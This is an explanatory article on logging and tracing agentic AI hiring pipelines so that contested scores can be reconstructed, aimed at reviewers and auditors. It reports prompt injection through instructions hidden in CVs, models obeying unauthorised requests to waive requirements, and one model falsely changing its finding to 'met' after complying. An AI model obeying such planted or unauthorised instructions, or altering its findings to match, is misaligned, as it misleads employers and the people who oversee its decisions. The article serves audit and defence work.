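# How to reconstruct what an agentic AI hiring evaluation did when its result looks wrong

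## What is an agentic hiring evaluation, and how can its score go wrong?

In an agentic hiring evaluation, AI agents do some of the reading and judging of a job application that a recruiter would otherwise do. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own next steps and calls tools, such as a document reader or a web search. The agents work inside an evaluation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns an application into a score and a recommendation. Many employers buy the pipeline from a software vendor and use its scores to decide who goes forward. LinkedIn said in October 2026 that over 20,000 companies use its agentic hiring tools.

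When a candidate, recruiter, auditor or regulator says that a score is wrong, somebody has to find out what the pipeline did with that application, possibly months later. A number out of 100 gives them very little information. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review built around 40 works on recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) say that one of the field's persistent gaps is that scores for the final output conceal failures earlier in the pipeline.

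### From application to score

Designs differ, but the work usually falls into eight stages. At intake, the candidate uploads a CV and may answer screening questions, while the employer supplies the job requirements and the rules for using them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets out a reference design that keeps these inputs separate. The employer's text sets the rules and specifies which staff may change them, while the candidate's text is used as evidence and cannot change the rules.

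Next, software extracts plain text from the PDF or Word file. In many designs, the language model receives only that text. Some products check the extracted data. HCLSoftware's *Recruitment Assistant Agent*, the vendor's product documentation, describes a check that the data are clear and complete before the product sends the application on.

The pipeline uses the text to build a candidate profile, a structured summary of jobs, dates, skills and qualifications. It may also add information from outside sources. *An Interpretable AI Decision-Support System for Early-Stage Hiring* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov) presents an assistant that combines CVs with screening answers, code assignments and a limited amount of public evidence about the candidate.

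The model then produces a criterion judgment for each requirement, consisting of a finding and the evidence for it. The finding can be a label such as "present" or "absent", a grade from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. Some systems skip this stage and ask the model for one overall number, which a reviewer cannot break down by requirement. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), which describes a matching system already in use, reports that separate values for skills, seniority, recency and certification let the developers locate errors they could not locate from a single combined score. The system scores a feature like certification only when the vacancy mentions it, so that candidates do not lose points for lacking something the vacancy did not ask for.

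The pipeline combines the judgments, typically as a weighted sum, and compares the total with the cutoff, the score below which the employer rejects a candidate or sets the application aside. Roy and colleagues asked four language models for both a score out of 100 and a shortlist-or-reject answer on the same CVs, then worked out which cutoff best reproduced each model's own answers. That cutoff was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A cutoff of 60 is therefore strict for the first model and lenient for the other two, and a vendor who swaps models without adjusting the cutoff changes the hiring standard.

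Last, a person may review the result and either accept it or override it, replacing the system's score or recommendation. Someone with the right authority can also grant an exception, which waives a requirement. Roy and colleagues distinguish an exception from a finding that the candidate meets the requirement. Either can put the candidate on the shortlist, but only the finding describes what the candidate can do.

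Errors accumulate along a chain like this. ZenML's *Building LinkedIn's First Production Agent*, a case study from a software company that catalogues working AI systems, reports the LinkedIn team's calculation that two stages that are each right 90% of the time are both right only 81% of the time. With eight such stages, the figure falls to 43%. Even at 99% per stage, about one application in thirteen meets an error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later stage repairs an earlier one, so it is a rough guide at best, but it shows how a pipeline made of good parts can still regularly produce a small number of bad scores.

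### Fixed workflows and agents

In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. ZenML's *Agentic Hiring System Reduces Time-to-Interview by 60% for Small Businesses* (2026), a summary of a talk by two LinkedIn engineers, describes how the company built the first version of its hiring agent for small businesses this way, with hard-coded "if this, then that" branches. The team later replaced the branches with a planner, a language model that draws up a plan, carries out part of it, looks at the result and plans again. Zhao and Wei make a similar distinction, reserving the term "recruiting agent" for a system that adapts its next step to what it finds during the run.

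An engineer investigating a contested score from a fixed workflow can work out which steps ran from the source code and the application. These are not enough for an agent, which may have searched the web for one candidate and not for the next. When a document failed to open, it may have tried again or carried on without it. The steps can differ in each evaluation, and if nobody recorded them at the time, they may be impossible to recover. This is the main reason to keep an event log, an automatically written, time-ordered record of every model call, tool call and human action in one evaluation. LinkedIn's engineers capture such traces, including the tool calls and each decision step.

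In practice, the two designs overlap. The same engineers limit how many times their planner may call certain tools, and ordinary code assembles some of the replies that recruiters see. Much of what vendors sell as agentic probably has a fixed order of main stages, with some freedom inside each.

### Two real systems

LinkedIn announced its Hiring Assistant in October 2024. In the conference talk *Lessons Learned Building LinkedIn's First Agent*, Ramgopal and Hewlett, two of its technical leads, explain that recruiters upload job descriptions, intake notes and job postings, which the assistant uses to list qualifications and build a pool of candidates. It also learns each recruiter's preferences from feedback. According to ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025), specialised sub-agents handle intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach, screening and learning.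 The small-business agent has a single central planner instead. The second version of Hiring Assistant, which LinkedIn announced on 1 October 2026, combines applicant-tracking data, answers to pre-screening questions and a marker of whether the candidate is verified.

The assistant's learning matters when reconstructing a result because, if it adapts to each recruiter, the same CV for the same job could be rated differently under two recruiters, or under the same recruiter in March and in May. In ZenML's account of the small-business agent, for example, when a recruiter moves a candidate without a computer science degree into the top group, the agent asks whether the degree is really a must-have. If the recruiter says no, the requirement is dropped for candidates the agent evaluates afterwards, but perhaps not for those it has already rejected.

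LinkedIn also reports that applicants whom the assistant rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. Accurate ratings could explain this difference, but so could recruiters following the ratings whether or not they were accurate.

The other system comes from aiXplain, an AI company in California. *Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of agents. One turns the job description into a rubric, often with 12 to 20 criteria. Another reads the CV, interview transcripts and notes from the employer's staff, then rates the candidate Low, Medium or High on each criterion and cites the evidence. Others compare and rank the candidates. A language model ranks small groups, typically of five to ten, and a statistical model merges these rankings into one. The prompt for the group rankings forbids any justification,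 so the ranking that decides the outcome comes without reasons, even when a candidate's written report gives many.

Yuksel and colleagues found that 87% of the system's ratings fell within one band of a human expert's. This is a weak test because the scale has only three bands, so a rating fails only if the system chose Low and the expert chose High, or the reverse. A system that always answered "Medium" would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 78% if the human ratings were evenly spread.

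Their paper is also an example of why a description of a system cannot replace a record of what it did. In the architecture section, they describe the system as analyzing vocal tone and body language in recorded interviews, but a few pages later they concede that it cannot yet interpret either. Zhao and Wei place the system among prototypes that are "sometimes self-described as agentic", so by their definition it may not be an agent. That hardly matters to a candidate with a complaint, because there are just as many stages to check either way.

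### An invented case

The following case is invented, but its four requirements come from a backend-engineer vacancy that Roy and colleagues used in their experiments. A backend engineer builds the parts of a website or app that users do not see. The employer wants backend experience and skills in REST APIs (a standard way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (the usual language for querying databases) and automated testing. The pipeline scores one candidate from 0 to 100 on each requirement and takes a weighted sum.

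| Requirement | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend experience | 0.30 | 80 | 24.0 |
| REST APIs | 0.25 | 70 | 17.5 |
| SQL | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Automated testing | 0.20 | 60 | 12.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 53.5 |

The cutoff is 60, so the employer turns the candidate down. The candidate has used SQL for years and objects.

The dispute depends on the SQL score of zero. The candidate fell 6.5 points short of the cutoff, and SQL carries a quarter of the weight, so an SQL score of 26 would have been enough. The zero may be a judgment that the candidate has no SQL experience, or it may be the value the software enters when it receives no judgment. If the software had left SQL out and spread its weight over the other three requirements, the total would have been 71.3, well above the cutoff.

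### Where errors can enter

An error can get in at any stage, and several different errors would produce the same 53.5.

- Lost text. The extraction software drops a column, a table or a page, and every later stage works from a CV that lacks it.
- Wrong evidence. The model has the right text but relies on the wrong passage, or a web search brings back somebody else with the same name.
- A misread criterion. The vacancy asks for SQL and the model looks for one particular database product, or for a certificate the employer never mentioned.
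- Instructions hidden in the CV. A candidate plants text meant for the model, such as a claim that the manager has already approved the application.
- Wrong arithmetic. The software applies another vacancy's weights, or counts a blank as a zero.
- Wrong routing. The pipeline sends the application down the wrong branch, for example to the rubric for a different job. HCLSoftware's agent, which routes each profile either to specialised matching or straight to skill evaluation, has a junction of this kind.
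- A human change. A recruiter edits a requirement, moves the cutoff or overrides a score, perhaps without leaving a note.

To these one can add plain variability, since a language model may score an identical CV differently on another day.

Hiring evaluations can be seriously vulnerable to instructions hidden in CVs. Roy and colleagues put such instructions into test CVs and found that models without any protection complied up to about 96% of the time. Warning the model that the CV is untrusted and marking off its text could bring that below 6%, although one of the four models kept complying under a defence that worked on others. Candidates plant such text to raise their scores, so it is unlikely to explain a score of zero. The defences might explain one, because Roy and colleagues caution that such controls may also affect how a model reads legitimate evidence.

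Recruiters can also improperly influence a model. If its instructions did not say who was allowed to do what, the model obeyed 65% of the time when an unauthorised staff member told it to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate.

Many errors favour the candidate, and hardly anyone complains about those. In the same experiments, the researchers deleted the evidence for required qualifications from CVs and asked four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The best model detected the gap 87% of the time and the worst 26%. In a real pipeline, candidates whose gaps were missed would advance with credit for qualifications their CVs don't show. Contested scores are therefore a skewed sample of a pipeline's mistakes, and an employer who investigates only those will misjudge where it fails.

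### Wrong scores and unwelcome ones

A score is wrong if it differs from the one that the employer's own requirements and rules should have produced when properly applied to the material the pipeline had. A candidate can sincerely object to a score that is correct by this standard.

Suppose the CV in the invented case never mentioned SQL. The zero would then be wrong about the candidate but a fair reading of the application, and the remedy would be to let the candidate send more information. If the CV did describe years of SQL work, the zero is an error and some step caused it. Or the candidate might accept the zero but object that SQL should not count for a quarter of the total. That complaint about the employer's policy may be a good one, but tracing will not settle it, because a pipeline can apply a bad rule correctly.

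A wrong score does not always mean a wrong decision. If the proper SQL score was 20, the total should have been 58.5, and the candidate was still below the cutoff. Two errors in opposite directions can also cancel and leave a total that looks right. A reviewer therefore has to check each criterion judgment, including those nobody has disputed.

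## What should the log record while the pipeline runs?

A reviewer needs a detailed event log to check each criterion judgment. Each entry covers one step, and most need only a few lines. Long items, such as a prompt containing a whole CV, can go in a separate store, with a reference in the entry.

### The fields

For each field, the table gives a question that a reviewer cannot answer without it.

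| Field | What it holds | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One code shared by every entry from one evaluation of one application | Which entries concern this candidate's application for this job? |
| Parent step | The step that started this one | Which agent ordered the web search? |
| Timestamps | When the step began and ended | Did the recruiter move the cutoff before or after the pipeline scored the candidate? |
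| Model and settings | The exact version that answered, and settings such as temperature | Did two candidates for the same job face the same model? |
| Full prompt | Everything the model received | Did the model receive the part of the CV about SQL? |
| Full output | Everything the model returned | Did the model answer zero, or did other software fill it in? |
| Rubric version | The wording, weights and cutoff that applied | Did the pipeline use the requirements for this job or for another? |
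| Tool calls | The arguments sent and the results returned | Whose online profile did the search bring back? |
| Retries and failures | A separate entry for every attempt | Did the document reader fail before the model judged the CV? |
| Acting account | The person or software account behind the step | Who dropped the degree requirement? |
| Approvals | Sign-offs, exceptions and overrides, with reasons | Did that person have the authority to drop it? |

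A run identifier helps only if every system stores it. A recruiter may override a score in the employer's applicant-tracking software, which may number its records differently from the vendor's pipeline. Without a shared identifier, somebody has to match the records by name and time, and can easily mix up two applications from the same person.

The log needs two fields for the model version, because the name a developer requests can be an alias. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source standard for monitoring software, has one field for the model requested (such as "gpt-4") and another for the model that responded (such as "gpt-4-0613"). If the provider points the alias at a newer version, the scores may shift even though the vendor's code hasn't changed, and the old cutoff may no longer suit them. The log should also record settings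 such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed, a number that makes the model more likely to repeat the same answer but doesn't guarantee it.

The log has to include the prompt exactly as sent. Vendors typically insert the CV, the rubric and the instructions into a template for each candidate, so a reviewer can't tell from the template alone whether the extraction software dropped a page of the CV. If an assistant learns a recruiter's preferences, such as not caring about degrees, each preference should appear in the stored prompt or have its own version number.

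The log should record what each tool call returned as well as its arguments. A web search run in March may return something else in May, and the candidate may have taken down a page it found. Each failed attempt needs its own entry, or a successful retry would overwrite it. If every attempt fails and the scoring software enters a zero, the log should mark that zero as a default.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that when one agent hands work to another, the log should record the task, where its inputs came from, which permissions went with it, and the result that came back. If the pipeline has a planner, its abandoned plans are also worth logging. A plan to open the candidate's portfolio, dropped after a failed download, could explain why no judgment mentions the portfolio.

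The acting-account field is nearly useless when people share logins. The entry should also record the person's role at the time, because roles change and models have followed instructions to waive a requirement from staff who had no authority to do so.

TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* adds that the employer should be able to reconstruct what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where the final human judgment came in. The trail should also show whether the employer used the score as one input among several, as a ranking or as a cutoff. An automatic rejection at 53.5 and a recruiter's rejection after reading the CV may look identical in a table of results, so each should have its own type of log entry.

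### A completed entry

The entry for the SQL judgment in the invented case might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | 48213 |
| Event | 48213-17, criterion judgment, SQL |
| Parent step | 48213-09, judge candidate against rubric |
| Start and end | 12 May 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:11 UTC |
| Acting account | Vendor's evaluation service, on behalf of the employer |
| Model requested | model-a |
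| Model that responded | model-a-2026-04-02 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 100, output limit 500 tokens |
| Rubric | Backend engineer, version 3 |
| Inputs used | Extracted CV text 48213-04, prompt template 12 |
| Full prompt | 5,910 tokens, in the content store, with fingerprint |
| Output | Score 0, evidence "none found"; full text of 90 tokens in the content store, with fingerprint |
| Reason for stopping | Finished normally |
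| Tool calls | None |
| Attempt | Second; the first, 48213-16, timed out after 30 seconds |
| Approval | Hiring manager approved rubric version 3 on 4 May 2026 |

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, a newly computed code won't match the original.

The reviewer can see from this entry that the model returned the zero and that the scoring software did not insert it in place of a missing answer. The timeout looks harmless because the second attempt finished normally and well under its output limit. The entry doesn't show whether the zero is right, so the reviewer has to open the extracted text, item 48213-04, and look for SQL in it.

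### How the entries nest

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span and the full set of spans from one run a trace. Each span except the topmost holds the identifier of its parent, so software can display the trace as a tree. Part of the tree for the invented case would look like this:

- 01 Evaluate the application
  - 04 Extract the text of the CV
  - 09 Judge the candidate against the rubric
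    - 16 Judge SQL, first attempt (timed out)
    - 17 Judge SQL, second attempt
  - 24 Combine the scores
  - 25 Compare the total with the cutoff

The conventions for generative AI give standard names to the contents of these spans and define separate span types for running an agent, calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents. If the vendor's agent framework, the model provider's library and the monitoring software all use the same field names, an engineer can put the trace together without translating between them.

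The field names may still change. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the site of the software company TrueFoundry, that the project moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. A vendor can adopt them anyway, but should store the version of the conventions with each trace so that a reviewer can still interpret the fields if their names change.

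A more serious problem is that the conventions make the instructions, the input messages, the model's answers, and the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in. Agent spans must include the type of operation and the provider, and the requested model if it is available. The responding model and the temperature are only recommended. A trace with the default settings could therefore show that the SQL judgment took four seconds and used 5,910 input tokens, but not what the model read or wrote.

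A developer can easily log model calls without recording the prompts and completions. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of Python is enough to start recording calls to OpenAI's models, but warns in a comment in the same example that developers must explicitly turn on the capture of that text.

The agent and tool spans also lack fields for a rubric version, a cutoff or an override, so a vendor has to add them. An international standard may help with general event logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* lists a final draft that sets requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for the project, dates the international standard to 2026. The standard covers AI systems in general, so vendors will probably still have to add the hiring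 fields.

### Linking results to their sources

The tree shows which step started which, but a reviewer also needs to know which step used which result. In the invented case, the SQL judgment (17) depended on the extracted text (04), but the two are on different branches. Timestamps don't show this dependency either, because many other steps also came before step 17, and a pipeline may judge all four requirements at the same moment.

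PROV, a model for recording where things came from, covers this kind of link. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it in 2013. PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a score. An activity is something that happens, such as extracting text. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity, so the word is much broader here than in "AI agent".

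W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains the model with an example similar to a dispute over a score. Betty, a blogger, thinks she has found an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The provenance record shows that one activity used a government dataset and a list of regions to produce regional figures, and that another used those figures to draw the chart. Derek was associated with both activities, acting on behalf of Chart Generators Inc. Betty now has a short list of places where the error could have been introduced, and she knows whom to ask.

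For the SQL score, the same kind of record would read, from the result backwards:

- Step 24 produced the total of 53.5, using the SQL score of 0, the other three scores and the weights.
- Step 17 produced the SQL score, using the extracted text and version 3 of the rubric.
- Step 04 produced the extracted text, using the candidate's PDF.

PROV treats each revision of a document as a new entity. Version 3 of the rubric is a separate item from version 2, with its own author and date, so a recruiter's edit cannot silently replace the text that the pipeline used. A vendor can get these benefits without PROV's formal notation, mainly by filling in the "inputs used" field in the completed entry for every step. The notation is more useful when records have to pass between companies that use different software.

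PROV was not designed for language models. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to AI agents, noting that earlier extensions for software agents predate today's agentic workflows. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, lists items that neither PROV nor OpenTelemetry fully captures, including retrieved passages, items in an agent's memory and the claims a model generates. It adds that PROV has no relation for one piece of content supporting or contradicting another. A PROV record can therefore show that step 17 used the CV text, but not whether that text justifies a zero.

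Wang and colleagues suggest recording how each link was established. The software running the pipeline can record directly that a step used a file. A person or another model can judge afterwards that a passage supports a finding. The agent can also declare a link itself, for example by citing a line of the CV. Wang and colleagues rate declared links as the weakest, since a model can cite a passage it did not use. If a hiring log doesn't label these types, a reviewer could mistake the model's own citation for something the system observed.

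### Recording who approved what

Some of the facts behind a score, such as who approved the model or the rubric, date from weeks before the candidate applied. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out a design for recording them. In one of its scenarios, a customer follows advice from a bank's mortgage chatbot and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved them. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, tickets and email threads in many organisations.

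The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software send an event when, for example, somebody deploys a model or changes a prompt template. The storage layer appends each event to a file and links it to the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. The third layer gives auditors tools to filter the events, compare two periods and export a selection.

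People's decisions go into the same file. Ojewale and colleagues define events for approvals, waivers of standard controls, and attestations, which are formal statements that, for instance, testing is complete. Each event records the person responsible for the decision, the reasons, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. The same fields would suit a hiring exception. If a manager waives the automated-testing requirement for one candidate, the scope field shows that the waiver applies only to that candidate.

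The design also allows extra rules for particular sectors. One example in the paper is a rule that nobody may deploy a high-risk system until the file contains an approval. A hiring version could block scoring until a named person has approved the rubric.

To explain a contested score, the log needs two things that the design doesn't require. The first is an identifier for each run and each parent step. The core record identifies only the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an auditor could find out what was live on 12 May, but could not pick out one candidate's evaluation unless the vendor put a run identifier into the free-form details. The second is the full text of each request and response. The sample software logs a fingerprint of each, with an optional short preview that it can redact by default. A reviewer can use a fingerprint to confirm that a given text is the original, but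 not to recover a text that nobody kept. For privacy, Ojewale and colleagues prefer such metadata to raw text. They suggest that events point to fuller logs under stricter access controls, and reviewers need those logs in hiring disputes.

They also concede that their audit trails show the order of events, but not whether one event caused another. In the mortgage case, the bank's staff would still have to analyse logs and interview colleagues to find the cause.

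The vendor and the employer share responsibility for logging. The vendor has to make the product record prompts, tool calls, outputs and plans, because an employer cannot add this from outside. The employer has to choose settings that suit its hiring process, protect the logs and make sure somebody looks at the alerts. If agents from several companies take part, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep the run identifier consistent.

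### Why debugging records fall short

Vendors usually already have some telemetry, the data that engineers collect to find slow or broken parts of a system. It may not be enough to resolve a dispute, because engineers mostly look for patterns across many runs, while a candidate's complaint is about one run.

To save space, many teams keep only a sample of their traces. If a vendor keeps a random 1% of the traces from 100,000 evaluations, it has 1,000, which is plenty for measuring average response times. But about 99 in 100 complaints will concern an evaluation with no trace.

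Truncation is harder to notice because a trace still exists. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warn that prompts and outputs may exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and let developers shorten individual messages. A prompt often opens with instructions that are the same for every candidate, so a log that keeps only the first thousand characters might lose the CV.

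The other danger is that the log will be deleted too soon. Engineers seldom need debugging data for more than a few weeks, but a candidate may complain months later. The law may also set a minimum period for keeping hiring records, and the default retention setting in a monitoring product will not be based on that period.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content externally and recording references to it in the trace. Its design allows the software to send content to that storage even when sampling discards the trace. This is close to what a hiring pipeline needs, but the event log must also be complete. The OpenTelemetry document still has a "TODO" where it should define a common way to record the references. Until it does, each vendor will invent its own, and should test that the references still work after an export to the employer.

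### What it costs to keep everything

Suppose a pipeline makes 12 model calls per candidate, each call uses 6,000 tokens of prompt and output combined, and a token takes about 4 bytes, which is roughly right for English.

12 × 6,000 × 4 = 288,000 bytes, or 288 kB per candidate

For 100,000 candidates this comes to 28.8 GB, which would fit on an ordinary phone. The entries themselves add only about 1.5 GB, at 30 events per candidate and 512 bytes per event. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites that size for logs that chain each record to the previous one.

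Storing repeated text only once would shrink the log. If 5,000 of the 6,000 tokens in each call are the same CV and rubric, the pipeline can save them once and refer to them by fingerprint. Each candidate then needs 17,000 tokens (68 kB) instead of 72,000, and 100,000 candidates need 6.8 GB. The log must keep the order in which the software joined the pieces, or nobody can rebuild the exact prompt.

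These estimates leave out the original CV files, saved web pages and interview recordings. Video could easily take up more space than everything else. But even if the text estimate is ten times too low, the vendor would need to store only 288 GB of text, which is manageable for a company that can pay for 1.2 million model calls.

Logging does not slow the pipeline much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and writing a tamper-evident record before it goes ahead. Over 12 model calls, that would add about a tenth of a second, so a vendor can open each entry before the step runs and complete it afterwards. If the software cannot write the entry, it should hold the application until it can, because nobody will be able to defend a score that has no record.

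Privacy is the greater burden. A complete store contains the CVs of 100,000 people, most of whom the employer did not hire, along with recruiters' remarks about them. Engineers who monitor response times don't need to read any of this, so it makes sense to store the content separately from the event log and give fewer people access to it. The log should also record each time somebody opens a candidate's file.

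## Which intermediate results should be kept for a reviewer?

A complete event log can still be nearly useless to a recruiter who has to answer a complaint, because it takes too long to read. The 72,000 tokens estimated earlier for one candidate come to roughly 54,000 words, or almost four hours of reading. Even if the software hides the repeated copies of the CV and the rubric, a recruiter checking whether the pipeline was right about SQL would still have to read prompts, identifiers and machine-formatted data for nearly an hour.

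An engineer may need every intermediate result, but a recruiter needs only a few, in a form that somebody who knows the job can check in a minute or two.

### What makes a result reviewable

An intermediate result that a reviewer can check has one claim, the passage the claim is based on, the rule the pipeline applied, and a place to mark the claim wrong. For the SQL judgment in the invented case, it could look like this.

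| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The CV shows no SQL experience (score 0) |
| Passage | None found in the extracted text; link to the text and the original PDF |
| Rule | Backend engineer rubric, version 3: wording of the SQL requirement, weight 0.25 |
| Reviewer's finding | Right, wrong or cannot tell; corrected score, reason, name and date |

Each record should hold only one claim. If the pipeline writes "solid backend engineer, weak on databases" in one record, a reviewer who agrees with only half of it can't mark the record as correct or incorrect.

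A claim that something is missing from a CV is harder to check because there is no passage to quote. The reviewer has to read the whole CV, which is usually short. The software should therefore show the original file next to the extracted text.

If reviewers can't mark a specific claim wrong, they can only override the final result. The log then records that they disagreed, but not which claim they disputed. The software should save the correction beside the original judgment and recalculate the total. For example, changing the SQL score from 0 to 60 raises the total from 53.5 to 68.5 without another model call.

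### The results to keep

Eight results cover the route from the candidate's file to the decision.

| Result | Form to keep | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The PDF or Word file, unconverted | What the candidate sent |
| Extracted text | Plain text with page references | Whether the text lacks anything on the page |
| Profile | Separate claims, each with its source passage | Whether each claim matches its passage |
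| Criterion judgments | Finding, passage and rubric wording for each requirement | Whether the passage supports the finding |
| Weights and formula | The version applied, including its treatment of blanks | Whether the employer approved them |
| Total | The exact figure, before any override | Whether the formula gives that figure |
| Cutoff | The value in force at the time | Which side of it the total fell on |
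| Exceptions | Requirement waived, approver, reason and scope | Whether the approver had the authority |

Some intermediate results are easy to keep in the wrong form. For example, if a pipeline rejects a candidate who scored 59.6 against a cutoff of 60, but rounds the score to 60 for display, it will seem to have rejected someone who reached the cutoff.

Information is often lost in the profile. Many systems store the profile as a flat list of fields, such as "SQL: no", which doesn't show whether the candidate denied knowing SQL or just didn't mention it. Zhao and Wei instead recommend a set of claims, each linked to a passage in the document and marked as supported, contradicted or unknown. In their worked example, a candidate's right to work stays "unknown" until there is evidence either way. A score from 0 to 100 can't represent "unknown", so a pipeline that uses such scores should also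 store a label. An employer who sees that something is unknown can then ask the candidate.

Each criterion judgment should quote the vacancy as well as the CV. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), which presents a method for grading AI agents' work, ties every checklist item to a word-for-word quotation from the task and fixes the list before grading starts. In hiring, the quotation would let a reviewer see that a model had looked for one database product when the vacancy required only SQL. Fixing the list would ensure that all candidates are judged by the same criteria. In tests, Yuksel and colleagues' ranking system instead rewrote its rubric in each of 30 rounds, so two candidates compared in different rounds may have faced different criteria.

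The ranking formula needs its own record because it can contain policy that nobody notices. The hiring assistant built by Filatova and colleagues ranks candidates with a configurable formula that combines technical fit, culture fit and penalties for risk. A candidate could do well on every requirement and still rank below others because of the penalties, so the record should also include the claim behind each penalty and the passage that supports it.

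Zhao and Wei also warn against burying a filter inside a single score. The invented case instead lacks a filter it may need. The vacancy lists SQL as a requirement, but the formula treats it as a quarter of the marks, so a candidate with no SQL and full marks on everything else would score 75 and pass easily. If the employer won't hire anyone without SQL, the pipeline needs a separate pass-or-fail rule, with its own entry among the results. Roy and colleagues note more generally that if the employer doesn't specify what happens when a candidate lacks a mandatory qualification, how strictly the requirement applies depends on the model's interpretation.

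### Why exceptions need a separate record

Roy and colleagues argue that a screening system should keep separate records of the source evidence, the judgments on each qualification, any authorised exceptions, and the resulting decision. Their main reason is that an exception and a finding of competence can produce the same decision.

Suppose the hiring manager in the invented case waives the SQL requirement for this candidate. The software could apply the waiver in at least three ways.

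| Treatment of the waiver | Total |
|---|---|
| Drop SQL and spread its weight over the other requirements | 71.3 |
| Give full marks for SQL | 78.5 |
| Leave the score alone and shortlist the candidate anyway | 53.5 |

The candidate reaches the shortlist in every case. But the pipeline would also give 78.5 to an SQL expert with the same three other scores. If the employer keeps only the scores, nobody can tell these two candidates apart a year later.

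This can cause trouble well after the shortlist. A manager may put the new hire in charge of a database. Another applicant, rejected with an SQL score of zero, may ask why the new hire got through, and the employer will need to know who granted the exception and whether they were allowed to. If the employer later compares scores with job performance, the waived candidate will be counted as someone who scored well in SQL but did poorly at it on the job.

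The safest arrangement is for ordinary software to record the exception and leave the criterion judgment at zero. A model shouldn't handle both. In one example from Roy and colleagues' second study, a model that gave in to a request to shortlist a candidate also changed its finding from "not met" to "met".

Roy and colleagues did not build a full record system, and they say it is an open question whether separate records help reviewers detect and correct errors. But an employer has little reason to wait for the answer, because exceptions should be rare, each needs only a few lines, and the employer can't separate them from the findings after merging the two.

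### How well models judge in different forms

The criterion judgments are the results that most need checking. The vendor chooses their form and can ask the model for a yes or no, a grade, a score, a label for each requirement, or a comparison with other candidates. Roy and colleagues' first study compared six such forms on the same CVs.

The researchers took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, a language model wrote a baseline CV that met only the required qualifications. The researchers then chose three required and three preferred qualifications. They made versions of the CV with every combination of the required ones removed and every combination of the preferred ones added, but never did both in the same CV. This gave 15 versions per job, or 210 CVs, which differed only in the relevant passages. *Measuring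 Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this method, which lets researchers know which CV ought to do better. Four models judged each CV 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

The "right" answers can be disputed. Fifteen experts compared baseline CVs with versions that had a single change, and about 80% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order. That is fairly low, given that the form highlighted the change.

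The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the model's average judgment fell when the researchers removed one required qualification.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Scores from 0 to 100 tracked the change best for three of the models, while DeepSeek did better with grades. Yes-or-no answers tracked it poorly. MiniMax shortlisted the backend engineer's CV every time, even after the researchers removed REST APIs, SQL and automated testing from it, although the CV's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5.

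This is a lenient test for the scores, because even a small fall in the average of 20 calls counts as a success, whereas a real pipeline might make only one call. The size of the fall is more informative. Removing SQL from the backend CV lowered the score by about 4 points with two of the models, 8 with another and 20 with GPT-OSS. Removing automated testing slightly raised the estimated score from two models.

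When a model gives one overall score, it applies its own weights, which a reviewer can't find in the record. In these figures, GPT-OSS deducted more than five times as much for SQL as for automated testing, while the employer in the invented case weights them almost equally, at 0.25 and 0.20. Roy and colleagues could estimate the model's weights only because they had 15 versions of the same CV.

The rubric form, which asks for a label on each requirement, produced the detection rates given earlier, from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications. To pass the rubric test, a model had to identify the particular missing qualification, whereas a score only had to drop a little, so the difference in results doesn't show that scores are more accurate than rubrics.

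The order of the CVs affected the comparisons. When comparing two CVs, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, 58% more often in Nemotron's case. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs, the strongest did best when it was listed last.

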